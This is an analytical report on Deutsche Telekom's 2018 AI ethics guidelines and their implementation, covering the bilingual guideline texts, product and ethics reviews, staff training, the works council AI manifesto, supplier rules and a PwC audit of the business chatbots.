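# Deutsche Telekom's digital ethics programme and how its AI guidelines were put into practice

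## The nine guidelines of 2018 and how they were written

In spring 2018, the German telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom adopted its Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI, a voluntary code of nine rules for its own work with artificial intelligence (AI). The EU AI Act, a binding law, followed in 2024 and applies in stages.

Deutsche Telekom, based in Bonn, runs mobile, fixed-line and internet networks. Its company profile, *Leading digital telecommunications provider*, reports revenue of €119.1 billion in 2025, 78 percent of it from international business, and about 200,000 employees. Its subsidiary T-Systems serves business customers, and it holds a majority stake in the American mobile operator T-Mobile US. The AI guidelines came from the group's compliance department, which is responsible for ensuring that managers and employees follow the law and the company's own rules.

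Deutsche Telekom uses the term "digital ethics" for its work on what is right, beyond what is legal, in building and using digital technology. Its *A look at our action areas* describes this as questioning the decisions behind how such technology is programmed, to protect people's dignity, freedom and autonomy.

### How the text came about

In the foreword to *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*, the bilingual booklet that contains the guidelines, Deutsche Telekom explains that the work began with self-driving cars and the question of how much a machine should decide in a critical situation. On a business trip to Israel, company representatives asked technology firms, universities and startups for their views on AI. The company argues that programmers need someone to give them ethical specifications for the algorithms they write, and that an appeal to "our set of values" does not supply these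 because cultures differ. It also places Europe between a liberal-capitalist Silicon Valley and an authoritarian-communist China, and expects whoever builds the key products and sets the rules for their use to lead the debate.

Manuela Mackert, Chief Compliance Officer from 2010 until July 2021, started the drafting. *We need a "Digital Ethics" policy*, Fulde's announcement on the company's website, reports that Mackert's team contacted all units that used AI or helped to develop it, and that she asked them to draw up a policy. The units included the research laboratories, IT security, data privacy, finance, customer service and T-Systems. The booklet also lists procurement and the company's design gallery, and mentions many workshops.

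Mackert gave more of the background in an interview, Ethisphere's *Deutsche Telekom*. Various units were already working with machine learning without central coordination. Mackert convened a group to devise "self-binding rules" and also consulted partners, suppliers, other companies and regulators. Mackert said compliance should lead rather than the engineers because business people think about costs and technology and "cannot calculate values", whereas a company can calculate the reputational damage and liability it avoids. This argument is at least as commercial as it is ethical. Ethisphere is also not a disinterested interviewer, because it runs the "World's Most Ethical Companies" award, and Deutsche Telekom cites its 2018 award in the booklet.

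In *How are Google, Facebook, and the other tech giants answering this question*, Mackert recounts visits to Israel and Silicon Valley, and conversations with Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. In Israel, Mackert met the Microsoft developers behind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after Twitter users quickly taught it to make racist remarks. The developers concluded that nobody can predict such a system's behaviour with complete reliability, and they built an emergency switch that deactivates a bot when, for example, it starts to use inappropriate language. Mackert noted that people still disagreed about where to place such control points, and that Deutsche Telekom would have to decide this for itself. The meeting probably influenced Guideline 7, which contains a "kill switch", though neither Mackert nor the booklet's signatories draw the connection.

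Mackert also hoped to join the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and other organisations that develops best practices for AI. The consortium welcomed Deutsche Telekom among 18 new members on 1 August 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018), so the company talked to the consortium while drafting the guidelines and became a member after publishing them.

On 10 April 2018 the company presented the guidelines to an "Expertenkreis Digitale Verantwortung" (expert circle on digital responsibility). A startup founder, a museum director, a professor, a school pupil, a teacher, a science-fiction author and the federal minister for family affairs took part. Deutsche Telekom calls the group representative of society, which is an overstatement for a panel that included a cabinet minister. The company also writes that it took the panel's advice to heart, but the booklet contains no record of the advice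 or of any changes made because of it. Fulde's *Deutsche Telekom launches forum for digital ethics* also dates the first public discussion to April; the website announcement followed in May.

### What the company promised

Each guideline consists of a short declaration and a paragraph of explanation. Five of the nine contain something an auditor could check, and in one case any customer could check it.

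Guideline 1, "We are responsible", commits Deutsche Telekom to defining who is responsible for which AI system or feature. The company also undertakes to know who is in charge of systems that partners supply, and to set conditions for entering a partnership. In the announcement, Fulde says the company must name a responsible person for every system and every function from the start. The booklet's wording does not require an individual's name.

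Guideline 4, "We are transparent", commits the company to telling customers when they are dealing with an AI, how it uses their data, and how far they can decide on the further processing of that data. Customers can check the first commitment by opening a chat window. The guideline does not cover employees or job applicants.

Guideline 5, "We are secure", prohibits processing personal data without legal permission, which European data protection law already prohibits. It also commits the company to keeping security measures up to date and knowing who has access to which customer data.

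Guideline 6, "We set the grounds", concerns the work before a system goes into use. The company promises to analyse risks and opportunities, draw up disaster scenarios, document everything fully and take great care to prevent "black boxes", systems that turn data into a result without anyone knowing how. The guideline applies to the company's own AI solutions, so a model bought from another firm falls outside it. It also refers to the "initial algorithm", which leaves open what happens if a system continues to learn. The promise to take care is a promise of effort, which is harder to audit than documentation because an auditor can check whether documents exist.

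Guideline 7, "We keep control", is the most concrete. Deutsche Telekom states that it can deactivate and stop its AI systems at any time, that it would rather stop a system than continue with data that someone may have manipulated, and that it can "reset" a system to remove false or biased data. A drill would show whether it can stop its systems at any time, though the guideline does not specify who may do so. Resetting a system is harder than it sounds, because deleting a record does not by itself undo what a model has already learned from it. Developers have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

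The other four guidelines are mostly statements of attitude. In guideline 2, "We care", the company promises that its systems will meet its usual technical requirements and comply with the law, its code of conduct, "ethical values, and societal conventions". The technical and legal parts can be checked, but they restate existing duties, and the rest of the guideline names no standard. Guideline 3, "We put our customers first", requires that any use of customer data serve a useful purpose for customers. It is also partly a permission. Where such data helps the company benefit customers, the company writes, "we embrace this opportunity". Guideline 8, "We foster the cooperative model", expresses a belief that human intuition and empathy complement the speed and memory of machines, but makes no specific commitment. In guideline 9, "We share and enlighten", the company promises to spread knowledge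 about AI, train its employees, and work with schools, policymakers and other companies. The courses and partnerships could be counted, but the company set no target for them.

The published guidelines are good evidence of what Deutsche Telekom chose to promise, and anyone can quote them back at the company. But to confirm that a particular chatbot has an owner or a working off-switch, an outsider would need the register of responsible people, the log of a shutdown test or the results of the Digital Ethics Assessment, a review the company later added for AI products. The booklet names no outside auditor and no penalty for a breach.

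The company has also described the guidelines' force in different ways. Fulde called them "binding for us all", while Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a short web version, describes them as "self-imposed". Both can be true, since a company can set rules for itself that bind its employees. The booklet does not list the subsidiaries that the guidelines bind, so its wording does not settle whether they apply to T-Mobile US.

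### The exclusion of jobs

A note at the end of the preamble excludes the effects of AI on jobs at Deutsche Telekom from the guidelines, whether AI enriches the work or makes it more efficient. This is a large exclusion for a company of this size, and it comes just after the company's statement that AI should extend human abilities and not lessen them.

In guideline 9, the company predicts that machines will take over many tasks and promises to prepare "our colleagues and our fellow human beings" for new ones. This commits it to training employees, but not to keeping their jobs. Four years later, the company and its group works council, the elected body that represents employees, signed a separate agreement on AI, the *Manifest*, partly to supplement the AI guidelines.

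### German and English

The two language versions of the guidelines differ in several places, including on jobs, and some of the differences change what Deutsche Telekom promises.

| Passage | English version | German version, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline 3, customer data | Use shall be clear and useful to customers | Use shall be useful to customers |
| Guideline 6, qualities of systems | Transparent, auditable, fair, fully documented | Transparent, comprehensible, fully documented |
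| Guideline 6, harm | Systems shall not unintentionally harm users | Systems do not harm users, even by mistake |
| Guideline 7, title | "We keep control" | "We keep the overview" |
| Guideline 7, data | Diverse and appropriate | Suitable |
| Guideline 9, jobs | "reshaped, rather replaced by AI" | Reshaped and, where applicable, replaced by AI |

The most important difference is that the German version lacks the word "fair". In its introduction, Deutsche Telekom does say it expects algorithms to run free of bias, and guideline 7 in both languages provides for removing biased data. But a system can treat groups of people unequally even when nobody can identify a faulty record in its data, and only the English version has a word that covers this. "Auditable", which means that an examiner can inspect the system, is also stronger than the German "nachvollziehbar", which means that someone can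 follow how a result came about.

The English sentence on jobs is ungrammatical and can be read in two opposite ways, as "rather than replaced" or as "or rather, replaced". The German is clear that AI may replace some jobs. The booklet doesn't state which language version prevails. The English is stronger on fairness, while the German is stronger on harm and plainer about jobs, so the differences seem more likely to come from loose translation than from intent.

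### Later editions

The edition of Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI* now online is dated 19 May 2018 and marked "Edited: 24-04-2026". An earlier edition is dated 19 July 2018 and gives 1 November 2023 as its last edit. Marie von der Groeben and Stefan Kohn signed both editions, and Mackert's name is in neither. Von der Groeben later held Mackert's post, and Deutsche Telekom's *Code of Conduct* (2025) lists her as Chief Compliance Officer.

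Between 2023 and 2026 the company changed the layout, the editorial credits and even the original date. It left the wording of all nine guidelines unchanged in both languages, including the broken sentence about jobs. Neither edition lists its changes, so comparing them doesn't show what the company altered between 2018 and 2023, but the forewords show that it altered something. In the English foreword the chatbot Eliza will "soon" support customer service in Germany, while in the German foreword a digital assistant already does, so someone updated the German version but not the English. The signatories also write that the company "recently joined" the Partnership on AI. The consortium announced this only in August 2018, so the foreword in its present form was probably written later than either date on the booklet.

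Much of the rest is out of date. In the April 2026 edition, Deutsche Telekom still describes AI technology as "in its infancy", gives chess programs and assembly robots as examples of existing AI, and reports that a German "Alliance for Digital Ethics" is being established. *Our action areas digital ethics* says the company has developed the guidelines continuously since 2018. That may be true of the training and advice around them, such as the professional ethics guide for developers, but it is not true of the nine guidelines themselves between 2023 and 2026.

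The summaries on the company's website have moved further from the booklet. In the short version of guideline 7, Deutsche Telekom says only that it can "intervene" in AI systems at any time to prevent harm, which could mean much less than shutting them down. The short version of guideline 6 covers only reviewing the data that goes into a system and does not mention black boxes. Guideline 9 is labelled "Explainable", which in AI research usually describes a system whose decisions people can understand, but the guideline is about explaining AI to the public. The full booklet is available from the same page, so the company has not withdrawn the longer promises. HT Group, its Croatian subsidiary, also gives guideline 7 a single line in its *Digital ethics guidelines on artificial intelligence*, but that line still includes the ability to shut a system down when needed.

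## Internal governance, developer guidance, training and product reviews

Deutsche Telekom checked products against its AI guidelines by adding ethics questions to two existing checkpoints. One was the Privacy and Security Assessment (PSA), which reviewed new products and IT systems for data protection and security. The other was a product and innovation board that dealt with all IT and AI products. American technology companies had added "AI ethics committees" to their product reviews, but Mackert decided against this, Ethisphere reports, because Deutsche Telekom already had plenty of bureaucracy and another committee might add friction. AI projects could eventually earn an internal seal of approval, which reportedly became a goal for many new product teams.

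Attaching ethics questions to the PSA gives them some force, because the PSA can hold back a launch, and developers don't have to learn a second procedure. But a security review mostly deals with how to build a product safely. A committee can include people the company picks for their knowledge of ethics, and it can also ask whether the company should build the product at all. The product and innovation board may have asked that question too, though Mackert describes none of its decisions.

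The Data Privacy Advisory Board, listed in Deutsche Telekom's *Our activities*, is an outside body that comes fairly close to such a committee. Its experts from universities, business, politics and independent organisations advise the Board of Management on "key issues" in data privacy and security, taking ethical questions into account. This is a more limited role than approving individual products.

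### How a product goes through review

The PSA is older than the AI guidelines. Deutsche Telekom's *PSA* (2016), a set of slides, presents it as the company's approach to "privacy by design", which means building data protection into a product from the start. Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2022) explains how the company sorts projects. It was the company's first yearly report on Corporate Digital Responsibility (CDR) for a German federal ministry's initiative. Member companies alone are responsible for the contents of their reports, so the reports are good evidence of the procedures Deutsche Telekom says it has, but weaker evidence that staff follow them.

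Deutsche Telekom reviews new projects and new versions of systems that introduce changes, and categorises each by criticality and complexity. Criticality depends on the data the system will process and how easily someone could attack it from the public internet. A chatbot that looks up customers' bills would presumably rank high on both counts. For especially critical and complex projects, security and data protection experts advise the team during development and examine the system, which cannot go into operation without their explicit approval. The company mentions no such approval for simpler projects, so those teams probably work with less supervision.

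T-Systems' *DevOps-as-a-Service is PSA approved* describes one example, a set of tools for software developers. A Project Security Manager and a "Data Protection Consulter" support such a project. The approval is for Release 1.0, and a later version with changes would have to go through the sorting again.

Deutsche Telekom writes in *ESRS S4*, the chapter on consumers in its Annual Report 2025, that outside bodies check the PSA's effectiveness as part of certification under ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, the international standards for managing information security and privacy. These standards don't cover whether an AI system treats people fairly, so the certificates are little help in judging the PSA's ethics part.

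Deutsche Telekom developed the Digital Ethics Assessment for products and services with AI components and added it to the PSA. According to the 2022 CDR report, the assessment ensures that developers comply with the guidelines on documentation, responsibilities and the avoidance of discrimination. Documentation and responsibilities correspond to promises in guidelines 6 and 1, respectively. In describing the assessment, the company doesn't mention the off-switch in guideline 7 or the disclosure to customers in guideline 4, though the three topics it names may only be examples.

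Deutsche Telekom lists the assessment under a commitment to analyse algorithmic systems for possible bias, document the results and judge whether they are acceptable. It marks this commitment as "implemented" but does not explain how reviewers measure bias, how much they accept, or who decides. Deutsche Telekom's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) repeats the entry word for word after another year of reviews.

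Mackert told Ethisphere about a "robust AI testing tool" that screens applications for compliance with the company's principles and for various kinds of bias. Detecon, the group's consulting subsidiary, describes a toolkit with self-assessments in which data scientists and product managers analyse technical risks and check whether they meet specific obligations. The toolkit also includes a "technology radar" for spotting uses of AI that might conflict with ethical guidelines or regulation. Detecon lists further development of the Digital Ethics Assessment among its activities. If these self-assessments feed into the review, the people who build a product supply at least part of the evidence about it, which is normal in compliance work but makes the reviewer's independence more important.

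The PSA's sorting may also miss some ethical risks, because its categories come from security and a system with low security risk can have high ethical risk. For example, a program that decides the order in which technicians repair broken lines would probably rank as uncritical, since it needs no personal data and no connection to the public internet. It could still leave poorer districts waiting longest. The company doesn't explain whether it also sorts AI products by their effects on people. If it doesn't, systems that are attractive to hackers would get the closest attention.

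### From AI products to all AI systems

By October 2025 the stated scope was wider. In *More than technology*, Wisselink (2025) describes the Digital Ethics Assessment as a standard procedure that all of Deutsche Telekom's AI systems must undergo, and says that all AI use cases and models are centrally recorded and reviewed. Wisselink manages AI products and projects at T-Systems, which published the article on its website.

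"Products and services" in the 2022 description most naturally means what the company offers customers, though it could include internal services. "All AI systems" clearly includes a tool that staff use to sort invoices or job applications. The central record matters too, because a company cannot check who is responsible for its systems without knowing which ones it has. Deutsche Telekom has not published the record, so outsiders cannot compare it with the systems in use.

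It is also unclear whether a system that "must undergo" the assessment has to pass it. The express release in the PSA concerns security and data protection, and neither Wisselink nor the CDR reports explain what happens when a system is secure and lawful but does badly on the ethics questions. The reviewers might block it, ask for changes or simply record the problem. How they respond is probably the most important thing to know about the assessment.

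Wisselink's article is good evidence of how a senior product manager understands the rule, but weaker evidence that coverage is complete, partly because T-Systems sells AI services and the article uses trust as a selling point. Wisselink concedes that pressure to launch quickly often conflicts with ethical standards and legal requirements, and that the decisions of many AI models remain hard to understand.

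### The professional ethics guide

Alongside the reviews, developers have a professional ethics guide, "AI Engineering and Usage", with best practices, methods and tips for applying the AI guidelines during development. *What that means for our employees*, an older Deutsche Telekom web page, lists four purposes for the guide: to help with ethical questions, to give employees a reference that helps them minimise their personal liability, to support a good customer experience, and to avoid delays by making things clear early. The second purpose, which is unusual to see in print, gives even developers with no interest in ethics a reason to read the guide, because they can point to it if they followed it and something goes wrong.

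Its best-known target, as Deutsche Telekom summarises it in the 2022 CDR report, is that every part of an AI system has a particular person responsible for that part's compliance with existing laws and guidelines. This goes further than guideline 1, which doesn't require a named individual. It also suits the way developers build AI systems, since one team may supply the training data, another the model and a third the software around it. If only the whole system has an owner, a fault in the data can easily end up being nobody's responsibility.

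The guide also requires AI systems to comply with all national and international anti-discrimination rules (guideline 2). In the 2023 CDR report, Deutsche Telekom adds that it uses quality assurance to keep its algorithms from excluding people from its services, or discriminating against them, without a "legitimate, rational reason". The qualification is sensible, since a company may refuse a contract to someone who doesn't pay. But somebody has to judge which reasons are legitimate, and the report gives no test for that.

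It is less clear how binding the guide is. Both CDR reports call it "selbstverpflichtend", roughly "self-binding", and the older English page calls it "self-imposed". The newer English page, Deutsche Telekom's *What this means for our employees*, calls it a "voluntary guide". Staff can ignore voluntary advice, but self-imposed rules can still bind them, as the AI guidelines do. The company may have relaxed the rule, or a translator may have chosen a looser word. The second explanation would fit the differences between the German and English guidelines. In its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025*, Deutsche Telekom writes only that it "provided" the guide for its product developers, which doesn't settle the question.

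Deutsche Telekom ranks the AI guidelines themselves higher, on the same level as its Code of Conduct. Somewhat oddly, they don't call for a named person, while the document that does is now voluntary. This difference hardly matters in practice if the Digital Ethics Assessment checks for a name, which it may well do, since its topics include "responsibilities".

### Training

Deutsche Telekom's 2022 CDR report lists e-learning courses, a "learning journey" (a planned series of courses) and a roadshow that visited company sites, all for the whole workforce. It also lists talks and courses on digital ethics for employees who work more closely with the technology, with versions for apprentices, developers and data scientists.

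A year later, Deutsche Telekom no longer mentioned the roadshow and instead described workshops and online events held directly in development teams. Digital ethics had also become a fixed part of AI Explorer, a training programme for employees learning new AI skills. Beginners could take courses in AI and digital marketing, and more experienced employees could take data analysis and data science. Developers and data scientists also used internal discussion platforms to exchange questions. Teaching ethics within a technical course seems better than holding a separate event, because it reaches people while they are learning to build the technology.

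Deutsche Telekom does not report how many people took the courses or what they learned. For 2025, it mentions "a large number of information sessions" and "many training courses" on how AI works and on its opportunities and risks. It does give figures for other training in the governance section of its *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025*. Employees completed its updated human rights training around 30,000 times, and more than 80 percent of employees passed the mandatory data and information protection training at the first attempt.

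### Changes in governance since 2022

In 2022, the year after Mackert left, Deutsche Telekom founded an interdisciplinary digital ethics team in its central department "Law and Integrity", which is part of the Board of Management's area for human resources and legal affairs. According to the 2023 CDR report, the team develops digital ethics across the group, helps units apply it and answers employees' questions through a shared mailbox. Its brief included the coming EU regulation of AI from the start. The working group that handles the implementation of the EU AI Act, described in the Annual Report 2025, appears to be the same team.

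Mackert's compliance department had started with voluntary rules, but the new team also had to prepare for a law. The two overlap, but a team with limited time will tend to deal first with duties that carry fines. The company doesn't publish the team's size, so it is hard to tell how much time is left for questions the law leaves open.

Deutsche Telekom later divided responsibility for AI among what its website calls a steering authority, a technical authority and a regulatory authority, which work together. The Annual Report describes them as "functional, technical and regulatory responsibilities", anchored at Board level. The company doesn't name the members of each or explain who decides when they disagree, for instance if the technical side considers a model ready and the regulatory side does not.

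On 12 September 2024, Deutsche Telekom announced nine principles for "green AI" (EuropaWire, *Deutsche Telekom Unveils Green AI Principles to Boost Sustainability Efforts*, 2024). They include "green coding", which means writing software that uses less energy, and transparent reporting of AI's carbon footprint. None of the company's nine AI guidelines from 2018 deals with energy or the environment. The press release also gives examples of AI that saves energy, such as better control of mobile antennas and of cooling in data centres, but it gives no figure for the energy that the company's own AI consumes.

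On 25 September 2024 Deutsche Telekom joined the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies promise the European Commission that they will start applying parts of the EU AI Act before they have to. Joining added little burden, because the company would have to meet the legal duties anyway, but it put its preparations on a public timetable.

Employees also have a self-test, the AI ICARE Check, for their own decisions about using AI. It seems to be a version of the general ICARE Check, five questions from the compliance department that help employees judge whether to seek advice before acting in critical situations. Deutsche Telekom publishes the AI version with further points under each question, paraphrased here.

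| Heading | Main question | Further points |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Have I considered all the important information? | Do I understand the basics of how the AI works? Do the people affected know about it? |
| Compliant | Is the use legal and in line with company values? | Does it meet data protection rules, the EU AI Act and internal rules? Has the company approved this AI? |
| Accountable | Am I ready to take full responsibility? | Do people review the AI's decisions or answer for them? Can someone step in after an error? |
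| Resilient | Would I regret the decision if it were in tomorrow's newspaper? | Could media or customers scrutinise it? Have we informed and trained people and obtained approvals? |
| Empathetic | How would I act if it affected someone I care about? | What does it do to employees, customers and others? Have I taken steps against unfair treatment? |

The question about approval is the easiest to check, because the answer doesn't depend on the employee's own judgement. The newspaper question is common in compliance training and works well for scandals, but less well for small disadvantages spread over many customers, which no newspaper would report. According to the company's description, employees don't seem to have to submit their answers, so the test helps them judge for themselves and leaves the formal review to the PSA and the Digital Ethics Assessment. Mackert's team had earlier built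 a more interactive tool, an "AI-based check box" that led employees through the ethical and legal requirements of a task and could refer them to a human adviser.

### T-Mobile US

Most of this does not apply to T-Mobile US, the American subsidiary. The 2018 booklet left open whether the AI guidelines applied to it, but the Corporate Responsibility Report 2025 explicitly excludes it. Deutsche Telekom also writes that T-Mobile US does not use the PSA and has its own procedure for assessing the privacy risks of new projects. Wisselink's reference to "all" AI systems therefore almost certainly means all those outside T-Mobile US.

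T-Mobile US adopted AI principles in 2023 and published a Responsible AI Policy and Guidelines in 2024. A governance council of senior leaders oversees its use of AI. This is closer to the committee model that Mackert rejected, so the group now has both models. Deutsche Telekom attributes the separation to its decentralised strategy, under which T-Mobile US has long run its own affairs. It has not published a comparison of how the two models handle similar products.

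### Outside checks and missing figures

Most of the company's recent statements on AI governance are in the sustainability statement of its Annual Report 2025, which it describes elsewhere as "audited". *ESRS 2*, the statement's general chapter, says more precisely that the accounting firm Deloitte carried out a limited assurance engagement. In this type of engagement, which is a lighter check than the one on the financial accounts, an auditor does enough work to report whether it came across signs of a material error. The engagement provides some assurance that the working group and the Board-level structures exist, but it is not a test of the AI systems and doesn't cover documents that the company only links to from the management report.

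The statement doesn't describe any changes Deutsche Telekom made to the Digital Ethics Assessment for the EU AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets different duties for each class, so reviewers need some way to classify a system. The central record that Wisselink mentions would be a natural place to do this, but that is a guess. In the Corporate Responsibility Report, Deutsche Telekom lists new technologies, "especially AI", among five emerging risks and names liability for opaque or biased systems as one possible effect. It says it is responding by strengthening governance and security measures, but gives no details.

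The company has not published how many AI systems it has recorded or reviewed, how many it changed or refused, or how many received the internal seal. It does publish such numbers for its suppliers. In 2025 it counted 166 audits of working conditions and other requirements, which found 794 problems, and it reported how many of the resulting corrections were complete.

A count of refusals alone would be hard to interpret, because zero could mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams fix problems early, knowing a review is coming. The number of systems that teams changed after a review, with a few examples of the changes, would be more informative. Deutsche Telekom also has a commercial reason to publish it. Under the name Digital Ethics Consulting, the company sells other firms workshops, assessments of their "AI maturity level" and an AI certification seal, and those customers might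 reasonably ask how often its own reviews have found problems.

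## Evidence of effects on products, suppliers and employees

### Product changes and savings

Mackert has named the Magenta voice assistant in Deutsche Telekom's smart speakers as a product that the AI guidelines deeply influenced. Ethisphere reports that privacy concerns led the designers to make the speaker's lights change colour while someone is using the assistant. Before release, the team also dealt with a fault that made Magenta respond better to men's voices than to women's or children's. Mackert's contacts with American technology companies had helped the team learn from those companies' mistakes with bias.

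The account of the voices is plausible, because speech recognition tends to work worst for people whose voices are rare in its training recordings. But Mackert gives no error rates, so it is unclear how large the gap was or how much of it remained. A laboratory could have measured the gap by playing the same commands in different voices. It is also hard to credit the guidelines with the repair, because engineers would have had good reason without them to fix a smart speaker for family living rooms that misunderstood women and children. The light is even weaker evidence, since Amazon's Echo, on sale years before the guidelines, also lit up when it was listening.

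*Digital ethics framework for Deutsche Telekom*, from the consulting subsidiary Detecon, lists reductions of up to 50 percent in compliance risks and up to 30 percent in costs, and savings of up to 50 percent from planning early for future AI regulation. These figures appear under the heading "Measurable results", but they are estimates or predictions, and the text attributes the first two to unnamed experts.

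Detecon gives no baseline for its claim that compliance risk falls by "up to 50 percent", and doesn't explain whether this means fewer breaches, smaller fines or just better answers on a questionnaire. The claim would be true even if the reduction were zero. The cost figure covers only the framework's own process for testing AI, and is a prediction that self-assessments will make the checks cheaper. Both figures are very weak evidence of an effect because Detecon helped to build the framework and uses it to advertise its services.

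### Rules for suppliers

In July 2020 Deutsche Telekom added AI principles to its Supplier Code of Conduct, the rules for firms that sell to it. In an interview published by Deutsche Telekom, Rainer Hoff, who spoke for procurement, said that new suppliers must comply with the code to pass "prequalification", the check they go through before the company considers them. Their compliance is also monitored regularly once they start doing business with the company. Mackert gave chatbots for maintenance support and the smart speaker as examples of products with bought-in AI.

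Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022), the agreement with the group works council, summarises what the code requires of AI systems that the company buys. People must be able to follow and document how these systems work. The systems must also be accessible and free of discrimination, and have an emergency off-switch and some means of monitoring. These requirements partly close a gap in guideline 6, which covers only the company's own AI solutions.

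A supplier can accept a code without changing anything, so the code's effect depends on the checks. Deutsche Telekom later used its AI testing tool to help suppliers bring their products up to standard, which is more useful in practice than a contract clause. But neither Hoff nor Mackert reported how many suppliers had failed the check or changed a product because of it, and in its 2023 CDR report Deutsche Telekom mentions only that the code contains a passage on responsibility. Bargaining power probably matters too, because a small software firm has good reason to open its documentation to a customer of this size, while a leading maker of AI models has much less.

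### The works council manifesto

The manifesto of 21 October 2022 is better evidence than the supplier code, because a party with different interests had to agree to it. It covers learning IT systems that affect employees and consists of a charter of principles and a plan for working out detailed rules later.

The charter gives employees several protections that the AI guidelines lack. The company must tell them when they are interacting with a learning machine. Only humans may make personnel decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on employees, and employees can demand a review of a machine's conclusions that affect them personally. The company may not use AI to find out employees' political opinions, beliefs, union membership or sexual orientation, to analyse or influence their emotions or mental state, or to attribute character traits to them. Using employees' biometric data,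 or AI meant to improve their wellbeing, requires a works agreement, a binding contract between employer and works council. For monitoring performance and behaviour, the charter relies on an existing works agreement on IT systems.

European data protection law already restricted decisions made solely by machines, in almost the same words as the manifesto but with exceptions that the manifesto doesn't have. The ban on analysing emotions came before the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which took effect only in February 2025 and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

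The manifesto bases the amount of scrutiny on a system's criticality, but the two sides had no scale for measuring criticality when they signed it. They agreed to run five "model tests" on AI systems already in use to learn which factors make a system critical and what rules each level of criticality needs. Each system that affects employees also gets a profile with a reasoned proposal for its risk class. The profile describes the system's data sources, how far it may draw conclusions by itself, and any experience with its accuracy and bias. Affected employees take part in a hazard analysis during testing or training.

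A joint panel, with four permanent members from each side, issues a recommendation on every system that poses a high risk to employees. If the sides disagree about a system's risk class, either can ask the panel to propose one. But each side must vote as a bloc, so there are in effect two votes. The manifesto has no tie-breaker, so the panel could easily deadlock over the disputes it is supposed to settle. Telekom MMS, a company in the same group, or a body with comparable experience assesses effects beyond data protection. The works council can hire an outside expert within the limits of German law.

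Individual employees probably could not enforce the manifesto in court. It describes its contents as first principles, sets no penalties, and leaves the detailed rules to a planned annex to the works agreement on IT systems. Under German law, works agreements give employees rights they can enforce in a labour court, but the manifesto is not labelled as one. Employees can demand a review if they think a system has judged them unfairly, and they can report misuse to the panel or the works council without consequences under employment law. To sue, they would probably have to rely on the existing works agreement, the annex or data protection law.

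German law gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees, and the manifesto lets them demand an unscheduled check if there are signs that a system is going wrong or that someone is misusing it.

The manifesto entitles call-centre employees to know when they are working with an AI, but it does not guarantee jobs. It lists "good work" and social acceptability among the qualities an AI system should have, and says new business models are expected to have a positive effect on employment. The lack of a guarantee matters more now than it did in 2022. *'It's goosebumps'* (Dina, 2026) reports a talk by Kartik Sheth, Deutsche Telekom's chief AI officer, who said that the share of customer contacts handled by human staff is falling by one or two percentage points a month. At that rate it would fall 12 to 24 points in a year, though Sheth also said that progress gets much harder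 once an AI agent handles 40 percent of the calls of a given type.

Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik*, a press briefing from September 2026, presents the manifesto as proof that human control can be an agreed limit as well as a technical option. Its summary of the manifesto describes the rules but mentions no case in which the works council used them to stop or change a system. One such case would be better evidence of an effect than the text of the agreement.

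### The audit of the business chatbots

The accounting firm PwC Germany audited one group of Deutsche Telekom's AI products, the voicebots and chatbots it offers business customers with its partner Cognigy. PwC used AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Petra Justenhoven, a member of PwC Germany's management board, said the result confirmed compliance with the criteria, as quoted in Riepl's *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs*.

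AIC4 covers security, robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, from development to operation. Unlike Deloitte's review of the company's sustainability statement, the audit examined AI products. It is the only outside check of this kind that Deutsche Telekom cites in its CDR reports for 2022 and 2023.

Riepl's announcement, however, advertises "Unbiased artificial intelligence", a claim that AIC4 cannot support. BSI explains in its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* that it has no mandate to judge ethical or moral questions and that AIC4 therefore considers bias only where it affects information security. A chatbot that gave worse answers to people who write imperfect German could pass the audit. The provider itself analyses how much explanation its system needs, and the auditor documents the result in the report. The audit also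 doesn't establish whether the service processes personal data lawfully.

T Cloud Public's *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog* refers to a "BSI report" that confirms the bots' security and compliance. But the BSI doesn't choose the auditors, take part in audits or receive the reports, and no procedure exists for certifying that a provider meets AIC4. The BSI advises customers to request the audit report and analyse it closely, because a service can have a report and still not suit their purpose. Any limitations PwC found would be in that report, while the announcement contains only the favourable result.

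In its 2022 CDR report, Deutsche Telekom cited the audit under a commitment that its algorithms do not reproduce an "unfair status quo". The audit was poor evidence for this, since AIC4 doesn't test for unfairness. The company also called itself the first in Germany to have had such an audit, although Riepl had written "one of the first". A year later, it cited staff training in spotting bias and internal quality checks under the same commitment instead. Training is more relevant to bias, but the change replaced an outside check with internal ones. The company gave no reason for it.

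Waldemar Mach, a product manager, promised that the company would have the audit repeated regularly. A Deutsche Telekom flyer, with a file name dated December 2025, still advertises the Cognigy platform as fulfilling AIC4. The BSI has deliberately left the current AIC4 catalogue unrevised while work on international standards continues. It notes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is not an explicit focus of the catalogue. Developers now routinely train language models this way, so even a recent audit may not cover an important part of how a modern chatbot works.

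### Language models and the black-box promise

In guideline 6 the company promised to take great care to prevent black boxes, but many of its newer products depend on large language models, and even the makers of these models can explain only parts of how they arrive at a particular answer. The main feature of the company's 2025 "AI Phone" is an assistant from the American startup Perplexity. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's work with OpenAI had moved from pilot to production in live calls, customer care, network automation and internal tools.

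Models from other firms fall outside the guideline's wording, but customers who buy a Telekom product are unlikely to make that distinction.

Deutsche Telekom can still control where a model runs, what data it receives and what it may do. In the September 2026 briefing, the company describes this approach for AI agents, which can take actions such as changing a customer's record. Each agent gets a digital identity and only the access rights it needs, so the company can trace which agent did what. This is more achievable than explaining a language model, but the company can learn from a log that an agent changed a contract without learning why the model did so. The company also concedes that a person who clicks through thousands of approvals a day may not have real control.

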